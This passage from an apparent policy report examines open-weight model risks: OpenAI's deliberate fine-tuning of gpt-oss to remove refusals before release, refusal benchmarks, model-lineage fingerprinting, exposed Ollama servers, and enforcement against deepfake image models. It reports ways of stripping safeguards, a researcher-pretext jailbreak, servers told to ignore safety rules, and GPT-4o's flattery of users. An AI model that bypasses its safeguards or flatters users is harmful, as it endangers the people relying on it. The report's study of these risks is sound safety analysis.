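The researchers also tried teaching models false information about biological weapons. They had Claude rewrite thousands of documents to include errors, then mixed the rewritten documents into the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' test scores, perhaps because the false documents still taught them how biologists write.

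### Releasing a model in stages

None of these defences lets a developer undo a release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote about it.

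Staged release, which Z.AI used for GLM-5.3, gives the developer a chance to find such problems before it publishes the weights. Casper and colleagues note that a developer using its own fine-tuning service as a rehearsal for release would probably not want to block harmful training data. The rehearsal is meant to show what people will do once they have the weights, and blocking the data would hide that.

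People who plan serious misuse may wait until a model's weights are released, because the provider of a hosted service can monitor them. A hosted trial that passes without incident is therefore better evidence that the model has no obvious faults than that nobody will misuse it after the weights are released.

Some technical methods fall between hosting a model and releasing it fully. The developer can keep a few layers of the model on its own server while the rest runs on the user's computer. The two computers must then communicate for every token, which slows the model down, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. A developer could also lock a model to approved hardware, but few users have the specialised equipment. Encrypting the whole model so that it runs only with the developer's help currently works only for models with tens of millions of weights, far fewer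 than Kimi K3 has.

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers move to the last stage, publishing an advanced model's weights, only after showing that they can manage the risks. This requires testing what the model could do for someone who has removed its safeguards.

### Testing gpt-oss after making it worse on purpose

Most safety tests give a model difficult requests and examine its answers. Che, Casper and colleagues argue in *Model tampering attacks enable more rigorous evaluations of LLM capabilities* that such tests give only a lower bound on the harm a model can do, since an attacker may find a request that draws a more harmful answer or may change the weights.

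OpenAI therefore tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as it could before releasing it. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train the model substantially further but could not build one like it from scratch.

They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its general abilities stayed about the same. For biology, they then trained it to answer difficult questions using a web browser, and to find mistakes that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted into laboratory protocols. For hacking, they trained a version on 264 puzzles in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

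The biology version did considerably better than the released model, partly because it no longer refused. On long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the biology version beat the experts' baseline of 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. In separate tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average.

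The extra training hardly improved gpt-oss's hacking. The original model had not refused any of the hacking tests, so removing refusals gained the attackers nothing. Most of its failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up too early. Neither version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints, and neither did o3.

Two comparisons supported the release of gpt-oss. The altered version was weaker overall than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk level, so OpenAI took the altered version to be below that level too. For biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss did before the extra training, so the release seemed to add little risk. It may have added even less, because the researchers had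 not given rival models the same dangerous training.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations in its *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025). OpenAI adopted nine of them. METR judged that OpenAI had fully addressed five of the six most urgent recommendations and partly addressed the other, which asked for clear criteria for the "High" level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not disclose them, so outsiders cannot check how close the altered model came to the limit.

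METR's independence also had limits. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI had to approve its published review, and it could recommend only what OpenAI could carry out in 14 working days. OpenAI did not ask METR whether it should release the model.

The test depended heavily on the attacker OpenAI imagined. METR gives an example that OpenAI's scenario did not cover, in which a biology start-up retrains gpt-oss extensively for legitimate reasons and publishes the result for others to build on. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) finds that developers often leave such assumptions vague and proposes that they specify an attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and available time before testing.

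The test also could not cover methods developed later. Gpt-oss's weights will stay the same, but somebody in 2027 may have better training data, better software for running agents and a stronger model to help. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more varied data or better tools might have produced a more dangerous model even in 2025. They tested biology and hacking but not the ability to improve AI systems, because they thought the model was far from dangerous in that area.

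The International AI Safety Report warns that comparing each release with existing models also lets small risks accumulate. If each of five successive releases scores three points higher than the best open model before it, each adds only a little risk, but the last is 15 points above the starting level. Wallace and colleagues therefore say developers should also consider the absolute level of risk, and expect that even small open models may eventually reach "High".

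### Differences between developers

Despite its gaps, OpenAI's test went further than most. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it to be harmful before release.

*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, proposes four criteria for adapting safety evaluations to the particular risks of open weights. The researchers reviewed 37 families of models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four criteria, and most met none. People choosing between open models therefore usually lack the evidence that Paskov and colleagues consider necessary. The result does not mean that the other 36 families are unsafe, because the criteria are the researchers' own and the industry has not agreed to them.

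Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest grade and gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, and its grades cover companies' governance and research as well as their models. Its earlier *Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning* (2025) found no tamper-resistant safeguards in the weights that Meta, xAI, Z.AI and Alibaba had published.

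AI developers have no common standard for releasing models, as Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1 show. In 2025 Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4's weights private and gave the model extra protections because it might help people make biological or other weapons. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek's open-weight R1, after an update in May 2025, outscored Opus 4 on a general capability index. General scores are a poor measure of weapons knowledge, so R1 may have been less dangerous than Opus 4, but outsiders had no good way to tell without comparable tests of both models.

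The benchmark in *Guardrails Under Test* found clear differences in how 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, respond to requests for help with terrorism when their safeguards are still in place. Across nearly 2,500 graded answers, the models fully refused 57% of the time. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest, followed closely by MiniMax from China, so openness did not determine how safe a model was on release.

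A benchmark of 27 models included two whose refusals someone had removed by changing the weights, and these complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, compliance rose from 17% when users stated a harmful purpose to 42% when they claimed to be researchers.

### Differences between versions and hosts

Models with nearly the same name can also behave very differently. F5 (2026), a company that sells security products, tested several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The version with 4 billion weights scored 80 on F5's safety index, and the version with 2 billion scored less than 2. F5 considers both useful for summarising and searching documents. A company that chose the smaller version to save money could lose almost all the refusals, even if no one had tampered with the model.

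Changes made after release add to these differences. Casper and colleagues list quantisation, merging and pruning (deleting some of the weights) among the modifications that can make a model less safe. The developer tests one version, but users may run a compressed copy of a merged derivative that nobody has tested. *MAIAM* argues that the gap between the tested model and the one in use widens with each generation of derivatives. A watermark might reveal where a derivative came from, but it would not restore the missing safeguards.

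A host can affect how many harmful requests get answered even if it doesn't change the model's weights. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests, and its developer's service has a filter that stops 90% of the rest. The developer's service then answers four requests, while a company that serves the same weights without a filter answers 40. To compare real hosts, researchers would need to send each one the same requests with the same settings, and check whether it was serving the original weights or a quantised copy.

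Some hosts remove safeguards deliberately. SC Media reported that in September 2026 a start-up began selling access to GLM-5.3 and other open-weight models with their refusals removed. The start-up says defenders need such models to imitate attackers, and some security companies agree. Customers can add their own restrictions, but the start-up had not yet introduced robust identity checks.

Such services weaken the protection that comes from a model's size. Their customers need neither expensive hardware nor the skill to alter the weights. They still have to send their requests through the host's computers, and the host could log or block those requests or close a customer's account.

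## Tracking copies, modified versions and private deployments

A start-up that sells access to models that don't refuse requests can read what its customers send. When people run such models themselves, outsiders need other evidence to learn which model a copy descends from, where it runs and what people use it for. Answering one of these questions rarely answers the others. A researcher can prove that a file on Hugging Face is a modified Qwen model without learning who runs it, or find a server in Virginia that runs Qwen without learning what people ask it.

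Outsiders can often tell which earlier models a published model was derived from. They can locate only some of the machines that run these models and can see almost nothing of how people use the models.

### Family trees built from labels

People who upload a derivative to Hugging Face can label it with the model it came from and its type, such as a fine-tuned version, a quantised copy, an adapter or a merge. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) collected the labels of 1.86 million models and linked each model to its declared parent, which produced thousands of family trees, some with chains of nearly 40 generations.

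One tree starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 147 models across five generations. Granite has 18 direct children, of which five are fine-tuned versions and 13 are quantised copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have children. The other 128 models in the tree all descend from those two, and one has many more descendants than the other.

If IBM discovered a flaw in Granite and warned the makers of all 18 children, the warning would not directly reach the makers of most affected models, which are further down the tree. Those makers may never have dealt with IBM. If the maker of the more popular fine-tuned version weakened its refusals by accident, that change could have passed to most of the 128, and IBM would not find it by retesting Granite.

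A model's main documentation on Hugging Face is its model card, a page that can describe its purpose, performance and risks. Laufer and colleagues found that 67% of models had one, though half of the cards had about 238 words or fewer and the shortest had 11 characters. Nearly all models with declared relatives had a card. The models without one mostly had no declared relatives, which also makes them the hardest to place in a family tree.

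Model cards also get shorter from parent to child. On average the parent's is about twice as long, and about 30% of derivatives have cards whose wording suggests that software generated them. A short card may be enough for a quantised copy that links to its parent, but it is a bigger problem for a fine-tuned version, because the parent's test results may no longer apply.

A derivative's licence can also differ from its parent's. This happens in 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs, or about 48,000, and the new licence is usually more permissive. For example, Google's Gemma licence forbids some uses, including sexual chatbots, and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the terms. Derivatives that don't keep the Gemma licence most often use Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such rules. Whichever terms legally apply, somebody who reads only the derivative's page will not learn of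 Google's restrictions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action, but some uploaders may simply choose a licence they know.

These trees include only the relationships that people declare. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) notes that the label is optional and that nobody verifies it, and cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of models on the site have no documented parent. Some of those models were trained from scratch, so the share that have a parent but don't declare it must be lower.

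Missing labels cause problems for people who publish models and people who build on them. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) surveyed both groups and found that 40% of publishers and 45% of users considered undocumented base models one of the most critical barriers to tracing which models another model was built from. Both groups rely on documentation when they hear of a flaw in a model and need to work out which of their own models or applications have inherited it.

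### Comparing weights

Anyone who can download two models can check whether they are related without asking their makers. Training starts from random weights, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights even if they have the same design. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. If *a* and *b* are the two models' weights, written as long lists of numbers, their cosine similarity is

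cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 if the lists are proportional to each other and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

Bin Adil and Aamir built a free tool that uses this measure along with three others. For a model with 7 billion weights, the tool takes about two minutes and reads a sample of 100 to 300 megabytes, always from the same positions, instead of the full 15 gigabytes. Quantisation does little to hide a model's origin. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

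The tool picked the right parent from eight candidates for all 13 models in its main test, and made no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. The test is too small to rule out a false-match rate of nearly 3%, even if the 107 comparisons were independent. If somebody used the tool to check a million unrelated models against Llama, a rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 false accusations. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed match, so the tool reports a match only when it calculates a probability of at least 90%.

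It can also estimate the recipe for a merge. Most merging methods take something close to a weighted average of the parents' weights:

*W* = *α*₁*W*₁ + *α*₂*W*₂ + *α*₃*W*₃, where *α*₁ + *α*₂ + *α*₃ = 1

The tool looks for the proportions of parent models that best reproduce the merged model. The maker of one merge, Monarch-7B, published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. Such estimates could help trace a flaw that came from only one parent. But an investigator has to supply a list of possible parents, and if the true ones are missing, the proportions may describe more distant ancestors.

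Such comparisons have already featured in public disputes. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and those of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, whereas unrelated models typically scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Qwen. The group's analysis later disappeared from the web, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could repeat it.

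### Comparing what happens inside the models

Heavy retraining or pruning can change a model's weights so much that comparing them directly with the original's no longer works. Some researchers instead give the two models the same text and compare their internal activity. Both methods produce a "fingerprint", a set of measurements that identifies a model and models derived from it.

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests six fingerprinting methods on 56 models from seven families. It evaluates most of the methods on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs of models, but evaluates PCS on 84 and 588 because PCS could not process one kind of quantised model.

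| Method | What it compares | Related pairs identified | Unrelated pairs wrongly linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights | 91.7% | 0% |
| ICS | Combinations of weights | 93.9% | 0% |
| REEF | Internal activity at one layer | 100% | 100% |
| CREF | Internal activity for chosen concepts | 100% | 97.9% |
| AttnDiff | Differences in attention between paired prompts | 100% | 71.4% |
| TrFP | Changes in activity from layer to layer | 100% | 0% |

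REEF identified every related pair only because it labelled every pair as related. Part of the problem is that its similarity measure gives inflated scores when researchers compare many internal values on few texts. With 200 samples of 8,192 values each, two sets of random numbers scored 0.976 out of 1 on this measure and 0.001 on a corrected version.

Correcting the measure did not make the method reliable. Seven unrelated models still had an average similarity of 0.69, well above the usual cut-off of 0.5, probably because models trained on similar text learn to represent it in similar ways. A higher cut-off would not separate related from unrelated models, because the base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.685 against a separately trained Qwen2.5 model but only 0.674 against its own chat version.

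TrFP, which Tang and colleagues designed, measures how much each layer changes the activity it receives. If *h* is the list of values entering a layer and *h*′ is the list leaving it, the relative change is

*ρ* = |*h*′ − *h*| / |*h*|

TrFP also records how this ratio varies between neighbouring layers and how far the activity has moved from its starting point, then compares these patterns over 200 texts. Its perfect score is promising, but it was reported by the method's designers. The largest of the 56 models also had only about 14 billion weights, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion.

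*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) also reports perfect accuracy in matching 76 derivative models to six base families. The margins were narrowest for merged models. An investigator with an unlabelled file has to decide whether the model belongs to any of the known families, which is harder than picking the closest of the six.

If a company serves a model without publishing the weights, outsiders can examine only its answers. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran an existing test that uses only these answers. They tried it on 160 pairs in which one model was derived from the other and 2,400 pairs of unrelated models. The rates they report imply that the test identified 146 of the related pairs and wrongly linked one unrelated pair. A developer could use such a test to find out whether somebody is selling access to its model under another name.

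### Finding out which model came first

A high similarity score does not show which of two models was derived from the other. Upload dates can mislead, because someone who steals a model may publish it before its owner does.

To tell which model is the parent, Li and colleagues add a third model from the same family. In a simple case, the parent sits at the corner of a right angle, with two children at the ends of equal sides. The directions from the parent to the children are unrelated: they are 90 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0. From either child, the directions to the parent and the other child are 45 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.71. The model from which the directions to the other two are less aligned is therefore probably the parent. This rule can fail if both children changed in similar ways, especially if one changed much less than the other.

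The method picked the right parent in 95.3% of decisions on 176 models from 16 families. Li and colleagues judged its picks against labels and descriptions on Hugging Face, so any mistakes there would affect the result. To use the method, an investigator must already know that the models are related.

A model's descent from another is harder to prove when several generations separate them. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that a trusted authority could use to settle disputes over descent, including false claims by people who want credit for somebody else's model. In tests on small image classifiers, similarity scores typically peaked at 0.83–0.88 between a model and its parent, 0.54–0.57 between a model and its grandparent, and 0.39–0.45 between a model and its great-grandparent. Unrelated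 models mostly scored below 0.20. If scores fell in the same way for language models, descent would be very hard to prove across 40 generations.

The authority would need the weights of both models. Shang and colleagues assume that the authority could get the suspect model's weights through the courts, but a developer can hardly sue over a private derivative it does not know exists.

### Marks planted before release

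Developers can make their models easier to recognise by marking them before release. They can add a faint pattern to the weights, called a watermark, or train the model to give a secret reply to a secret phrase. A developer can then test a suspicious online service by sending it one message containing the phrase.

How well these marks survive varies by method, and published tests disagree. *DNF* (2026) put marked models through two rounds of fine-tuning, each on 5,000 examples. One method's mark disappeared completely, while a method called Instructional Fingerprinting still worked every time and held up well when the model was merged with another. But *KinGuard* (2026) found that a version of Instructional Fingerprinting was unreliable after fine-tuning on up to 52,000 examples, and that merging quickly erased it. Both papers promote new methods of their own, and *KinGuard* reports that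 its mark survived merging almost every time. Given these results, a developer cannot be confident that a mark will survive users' later changes to the model.

Casper and colleagues report that hidden markers in a model's output can also become undetectable after the model is quantised, fine-tuned, merged or pruned. People make these changes for ordinary reasons, so many will remove the markers without meaning to.

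### What these methods cannot trace

A failure to find a match is weak evidence that a model is original, because each method has gaps. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool cannot yet align models of different depths, so it found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. Simple comparisons fail if someone reorders the weights without changing the model's answers, though ICS and TrFP allow for this. Someone with the budget to retrain a model extensively may be able to hide its origin from most methods.

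Distillation leaves no trace in the new model's weights, because none of them are copied from the original. Comparing Claude's weights with those of every published Qwen model therefore could not confirm or refute Anthropic's claim that operators linked to Alibaba distilled Claude.

Tse and colleagues conclude that people can, with some effort, defeat methods for tracing models, but that these methods still make anonymous misuse harder. This seems right for published models, but when a modified copy never leaves its maker's computer, an investigator has no file to compare and no service to query.

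### 175,108 machines open to the internet

Some private deployments are visible because their owners leave them open to the internet. Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. By default it answers requests only from the same machine, but changing one setting opens it to everyone, often without a password.

SentinelLABS (the research team of the security company SentinelOne) and Censys (which maps devices connected to the internet) searched for such machines for 293 days. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 7.23 million observations of 175,108 machines in 130 countries.

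The researchers saw 36% of the machines only once, and these accounted for less than 1% of observations. About 23,000 machines, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times each and produced nearly 76% of observations. Home internet connections often change address, so some machines seen once may be computers already counted under another address. The 23,000 are a better guide than the total to how many open machines offer a lasting service.

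The researchers also tried to identify each machine's type of network, using two classification systems. Under the first, 56% of machines were on the networks of telecom companies, which include home internet providers. Under the second, 32% were on the networks of large cloud companies and another 32% were on telecom or home networks. The label was missing for 19% of machines under the first system and 16% under the second.

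SentinelLABS probably overstates the problem by describing nearly a fifth of these machines as anonymous. A missing label means the researchers could not classify the network, but its operator may still know which customer has the address. An outsider also cannot tell from a label such as "telecom" whose computer it is. The type of network matters more for stopping misuse, because a cloud company can shut down a customer's machine, while security teams often have no authority over a computer in somebody's home.

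About 48% of the machines advertised tool calling, which allows a model to run code or operate other software. That makes an open machine more dangerous, because a stranger might be able to reach the owner's files or accounts through the model. However, the figure covers only advertised support, and some owners may never have connected any tools. About 5,000 machines were highly capable and had an average uptime of 87%, which would make them especially useful to an intruder.

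Identifying the owner of an open machine may not identify the person misusing it. The parcel-fraud gang, for instance, could write its messages using a model on a stranger's computer. Detectives who traced the address might arrive at a dentist's office where nobody knew the model was open to the public. If the gang also used the model's tools to contact other websites, that traffic would appear to come from the dentist.

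### Scattered machines running the same few models

The machines were spread over 4,032 networks, but most ran similar models. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 were the three most common families, in that order, whether measured by observations, machines or days of operation. The same 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, appeared on 48% of machines. Downloads from Hugging Face are similarly concentrated.

SentinelLABS calls this combination a governance inversion. Responsibility for running the models is spread over thousands of homes and server rooms, but nearly all of them depend on a few developers for the models themselves. Choices that Meta or Alibaba make before a release, such as how thoroughly to train refusals, affect thousands of machines that the company will never see. A flaw in the popular 4-bit format would also expose many machines at once.

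Concentration helps safety researchers, who can learn something about most of these machines by testing a few models. But a machine that lists a Llama model may be running a modified version that behaves quite differently.

The scan could detect only machines running Ollama that were open to the internet. It would have missed a hospital with a model behind a firewall, a hobbyist who kept the default setting, and the fraud gang's own gaming computer. Nobody knows what share of Ollama users leave their machines open, so the scan cannot provide an estimate of total private use. The machines it found may also be unrepresentative, because people who expose a model by mistake are probably less careful about security than a hospital or a professional criminal.

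### Why use is almost invisible

The scan recorded what the machines offered but little about how people used them. Its closest evidence of use was 201 machines, about 0.1% of the total, with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules. SentinelLABS treats this count as a minimum because many machines do not reveal their instructions. The count may also miss models whose refusals somebody has already removed, because they would not need such instructions.

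The developer of a downloaded model does not receive the requests that users send to it. The person or company running the model can keep records of those requests. A bank may well monitor how its staff use a model, but a criminal running one has no reason to keep records.

Monitoring is immature even at organisations that want to do it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a CAISI report, draws on 87 papers and three workshops with government agencies and about 200 outside experts. The researchers found that organisations share too little information about incidents and the components of their models, and that experts repeatedly asked for guidance on monitoring incidents. The report does not cover how models spread from one user to another, so it does not address the harder problem of private copies.

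The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI acknowledges that misuse is difficult to monitor after release. Özcan and colleagues note that the code instead encourages developers of open-weight models to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users.

### Indirect evidence of misuse

Tse and colleagues suggest three indirect sources of evidence for developers who cannot observe use directly: misuse of comparable hosted models, published derivatives, and shared warnings about incidents. They expect these sources to reveal some kinds of misuse, but not everything a hosted provider could observe.

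Misuse of hosted models is good evidence of what people try to do. If criminals use Claude to write spying software, others are probably trying the same with GLM-5.3, and the developer of an open-weight model can test how much its model would help them. The evidence is much weaker on how common each kind of misuse is. A provider that bans 500 accounts for phishing and five for making sexual images of real people cannot conclude that phishing is 100 times as common among people who run models at home, because those who want the images have more reason to avoid a service that blocks them.

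Records from hosted services may also overstate the share of misuse that is sophisticated. Someone attempting a difficult cyberattack may accept the risk of detection to use the strongest hosted model, while someone writing spam can manage with a small private one.

Researchers can download published modified versions of a model and test what they do. Thousands of these have been modified not to refuse requests, which is strong evidence that such models are easy to get. It is weaker evidence of harm, because security researchers also use them and nobody can count the versions that people keep private.

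A derivative's name can also be a poor guide to its use. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the most downloaded model on Hugging Face had "nsfw" in its name, an abbreviation used for sexual or otherwise explicit content. The model was a classifier that detects explicit images, and websites probably use it to remove them. An automated search of model names for sexual terms would have counted this safety tool as a sign of misuse.

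Incident reports come closest to measuring harm, but they depend on somebody noticing the harm, realising that AI was involved and identifying the model. A person who receives a fake parcel message can rarely do more than notice the fraud. Incident reports will therefore miss most fraud committed with private models, or fail to link it to them.

Investigators can learn far more if they seize a computer with the model still on it. They could compare the model's weights with those of published models to find its parent, or even an exact copy on Hugging Face. An exact match would lead them to the account that published the derivative, and the developer could test that version to see what help it had given. The download count might indicate how widely it had spread, but not who else was using it for fraud.

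Combining several kinds of evidence would help with some of these weaknesses. If providers detected less phishing on hosted services while banks reported as many victims as before, criminals might have moved to private models, or they might have become better at hiding from providers. If downloads of models without refusals also rose at the same time, a move to private models would be somewhat more likely. Noticing this pattern would require records from providers, banks and model repositories for the same period.

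## Enforcement through the companies that distribute and run models

A developer cannot recall published weights, but most people still rely on other companies to find a model, run it or sell what they make with it. These companies include model repositories, cloud companies, app stores, payment firms, search engines and social platforms. Banks and model repositories hold evidence of misuse and can refuse to serve the people responsible.

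The fullest evidence on what these companies can achieve concerns non-consensual intimate images, which are sexual images of real people made or shared without their consent. Open weights matter greatly to this problem. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

### What each intermediary can see and stop

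| Intermediary | Can observe | Can identify | Can stop | How users move away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model repository | Files, descriptions, download counts | Uploaders' accounts, and downloaders who log in | Uploads and new downloads | Other repositories, archives, direct file sharing |
| Inference company, which runs models for customers | Requests and answers | Account holders and payers | Single requests, accounts or a whole model | Another host, or their own hardware |
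| Cloud company, which rents out computers | Computing use, usually not the requests | The paying customer | The customer's machines | Another cloud, or their own hardware |
| App store | Apps, downloads and sales | Publishers and buyers | Listings and updates | Websites that offer the same service |
| Payment firm | Amounts, sellers and buyers | Sellers and buyers | Payments to a seller | Another payment firm, or cryptocurrency |
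| Search engine | Searches and the pages they lead to | Some users, through their accounts | Prominence in results | Direct links and chat groups |
| Social platform | Posts, advertisements and complaints | Accounts and advertisers | Posts, advertisements and accounts | Forums with looser rules, private groups |

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) draws on more than a hundred sources to map the companies involved in AI-made intimate images. It cites an audit of 85 "nudify" websites, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes. Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 53 let visitors sign in with a Google account. A few large companies could therefore disrupt most of the sites.

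App stores have similar influence. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 investigation that found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress people in photos. People had downloaded the apps 705 million times, and the apps had earned $117 million, part of which went to Google and Apple. Both companies removed dozens of them after press coverage. Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) reports fewer downloads, 483 million by April 2026, but slightly higher revenue. Neither download total measures how many people used the apps to undress somebody.

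Search engines help newcomers find these services. Ding and colleagues describe a test in which a researcher searched Google for the names of 100 public figures, each with the word "deepfake". Almost every search returned a deepfake pornography site on the first page. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked Google, Microsoft and Yahoo to steer users away from such material and show warnings. This would make the sites harder to find, but anyone who already had a site's address could still visit it.

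The operators of these websites and apps do not say which models they use, and Ding and colleagues know of no study that has traced the models. Some services may run open-weight models, while others may send requests to a closed one. When a repository's staff delete a model, they therefore cannot tell which commercial services, if any, they have affected.

### Hawkins and colleagues' count of deepfake models

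*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studied models that people had adapted to produce pictures of a particular real person. It examined the models' descriptions, tags and download counts up to December 2024, without generating any images.

They began with Civitai, a repository popular with people who make AI images, where uploaders can tag a model "Celebrity". They found 34,439 models with this tag, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total, or about 430 times per model. Not all of the people depicted were famous; one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

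The researchers then examined 15,349 variants of two open-weight image model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They left out rarely downloaded models and read the names and descriptions of the rest. About 2,080 were designed to depict a real person, and 96% of those depicted women.

The "Celebrity" tag alone does not show that a model is for sexual images. Uploaders also tagged 14.5% of these models "sexy", and fewer than 1% "nude" or "nsfw". These shares probably understate sexual use, because Civitai's rules gave uploaders a reason to hide it. The download count is also a poor guide to the number of victims.

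Uploading was quite concentrated. The 34,439 models came from 2,804 accounts, one of which had uploaded 975. Half of the accounts had uploaded only one model each. Closing the busiest accounts would have slowed the supply of new models, at least until their owners opened new accounts.

### Repository rules and what happened to the models

At the time of the study, Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represents. Civitai banned sexual or suggestive pictures of real people from its pages but did not clearly ban models that could make them. An uploader could therefore advertise such a model with an innocent portrait, and users could then make the sexual or suggestive pictures themselves.

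Hawkins and colleagues classified 18% of the Civitai models in their second sample as deepfake models, compared with 4% on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's stricter rule may have helped, but the researchers selected models differently on the two sites, and Civitai attracts more people who make pictures. Hugging Face still had almost 200 deepfake models, which suggests it mostly waited for complaints.

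Civitai also relied partly on the people depicted for enforcement. According to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026), when customers offered payment for a real person's likeness, the site sometimes displayed a notice limiting the result to non-sexual, non-commercial use. The notice explained how the person depicted could have the request removed, but that person first had to discover the request.

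In spring 2025 Civitai tightened its content rules and banned models of real people. According to a report by the news site 404 Media, cited by Ding and colleagues, users then copied more than 5,000 models from Civitai to Hugging Face.

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, studied a wider set of models, searching eight sites for image models whose descriptions advertised something that at least one major repository forbids or restricts. They found 23,947 by the end of May 2026. About three quarters advertised sexual or nude content, but only 935 advertised a real person's likeness. The total also counts versions and copies separately, so we can't tell from it whether the supply has grown or shrunk since Hawkins and colleagues' study.

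On 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai announced stricter rules, a large number of its models appeared on an archive site that publishes no content rules. New uploads to Civitai fell only slightly, from 451 in April to 446 in May. Wang and colleagues describe the models' appearance on the archive as a migration. But the archive exists to preserve models from other sites, so its users may have copied them in case Civitai deleted them, while the original developers stayed on Civitai.

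Civitai had already banned 997 of the models that Wang and colleagues found on the archive, or 12%. They could not calculate what share of all banned models survive, because they had no count of those that left no copy. They also report that 41% of all the models in their study were mirrored from another site. That figure depends heavily on the decision to include the archive, because every model on it counts as a mirror and these make up 85% of all the mirrors.

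The archive mainly uses an ordinary company, Hugging Face, to store backup files. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of these files to 942 collections uploaded by 424 accounts, so Hugging Face could remove many backups by acting against a few hundred accounts. But it may not notice the backups, because it relies heavily on users to report problems and 80% of the collections had a blank description or none. Wang and colleagues propose that repositories share digital fingerprints of banned files, which would let Hugging Face recognise a copy even if it has no description.

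Wang and colleagues found that two inference companies also offered 3,930 of the models as a service, so customers did not need to download anything. These companies are much better placed than a repository to stop abuse, because they can check each request and picture. They don't publish how often customers use the models.

### Payment firms and the closure of MrDeepfakes

Payment companies can act against a whole business without examining each image. In 2025, 47 attorneys general asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment companies to find and cut off sellers of deepfake intimate images and tools for making them.

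Civitai turned to cryptocurrency after mainstream payment companies withdrew, according to *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). It probably lost some customers, since paying by cryptocurrency takes more effort than entering a card number, but it stayed open. Payment companies also can't put financial pressure on the many people who share models for free.

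Payment records can identify buyers as well as sellers. In a case about stolen rather than AI-made images, the FBI used a payment company's records to identify at least 163 US customers of one website, according to RadarOnline's *FBI Moves to Seize 'Nude Leaks' Sites* (2026), a tabloid account of court papers. The site had stopped using that company and allegedly kept selling.

Losing a technical supplier can do more damage. MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for deepfake pornography, closed in May 2025 and blamed a "critical service provider" that had permanently ended its service. The supplier's name and reasons are not public. The closure came a week after the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, though nobody has confirmed a connection.

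### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act became law on 19 May 2025 and immediately made it a federal crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, certain intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. The ban covers AI-made images that a reasonable viewer could not tell from real ones. Platforms had another year to set up a removal process (National Law Review, *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect*, 2026).

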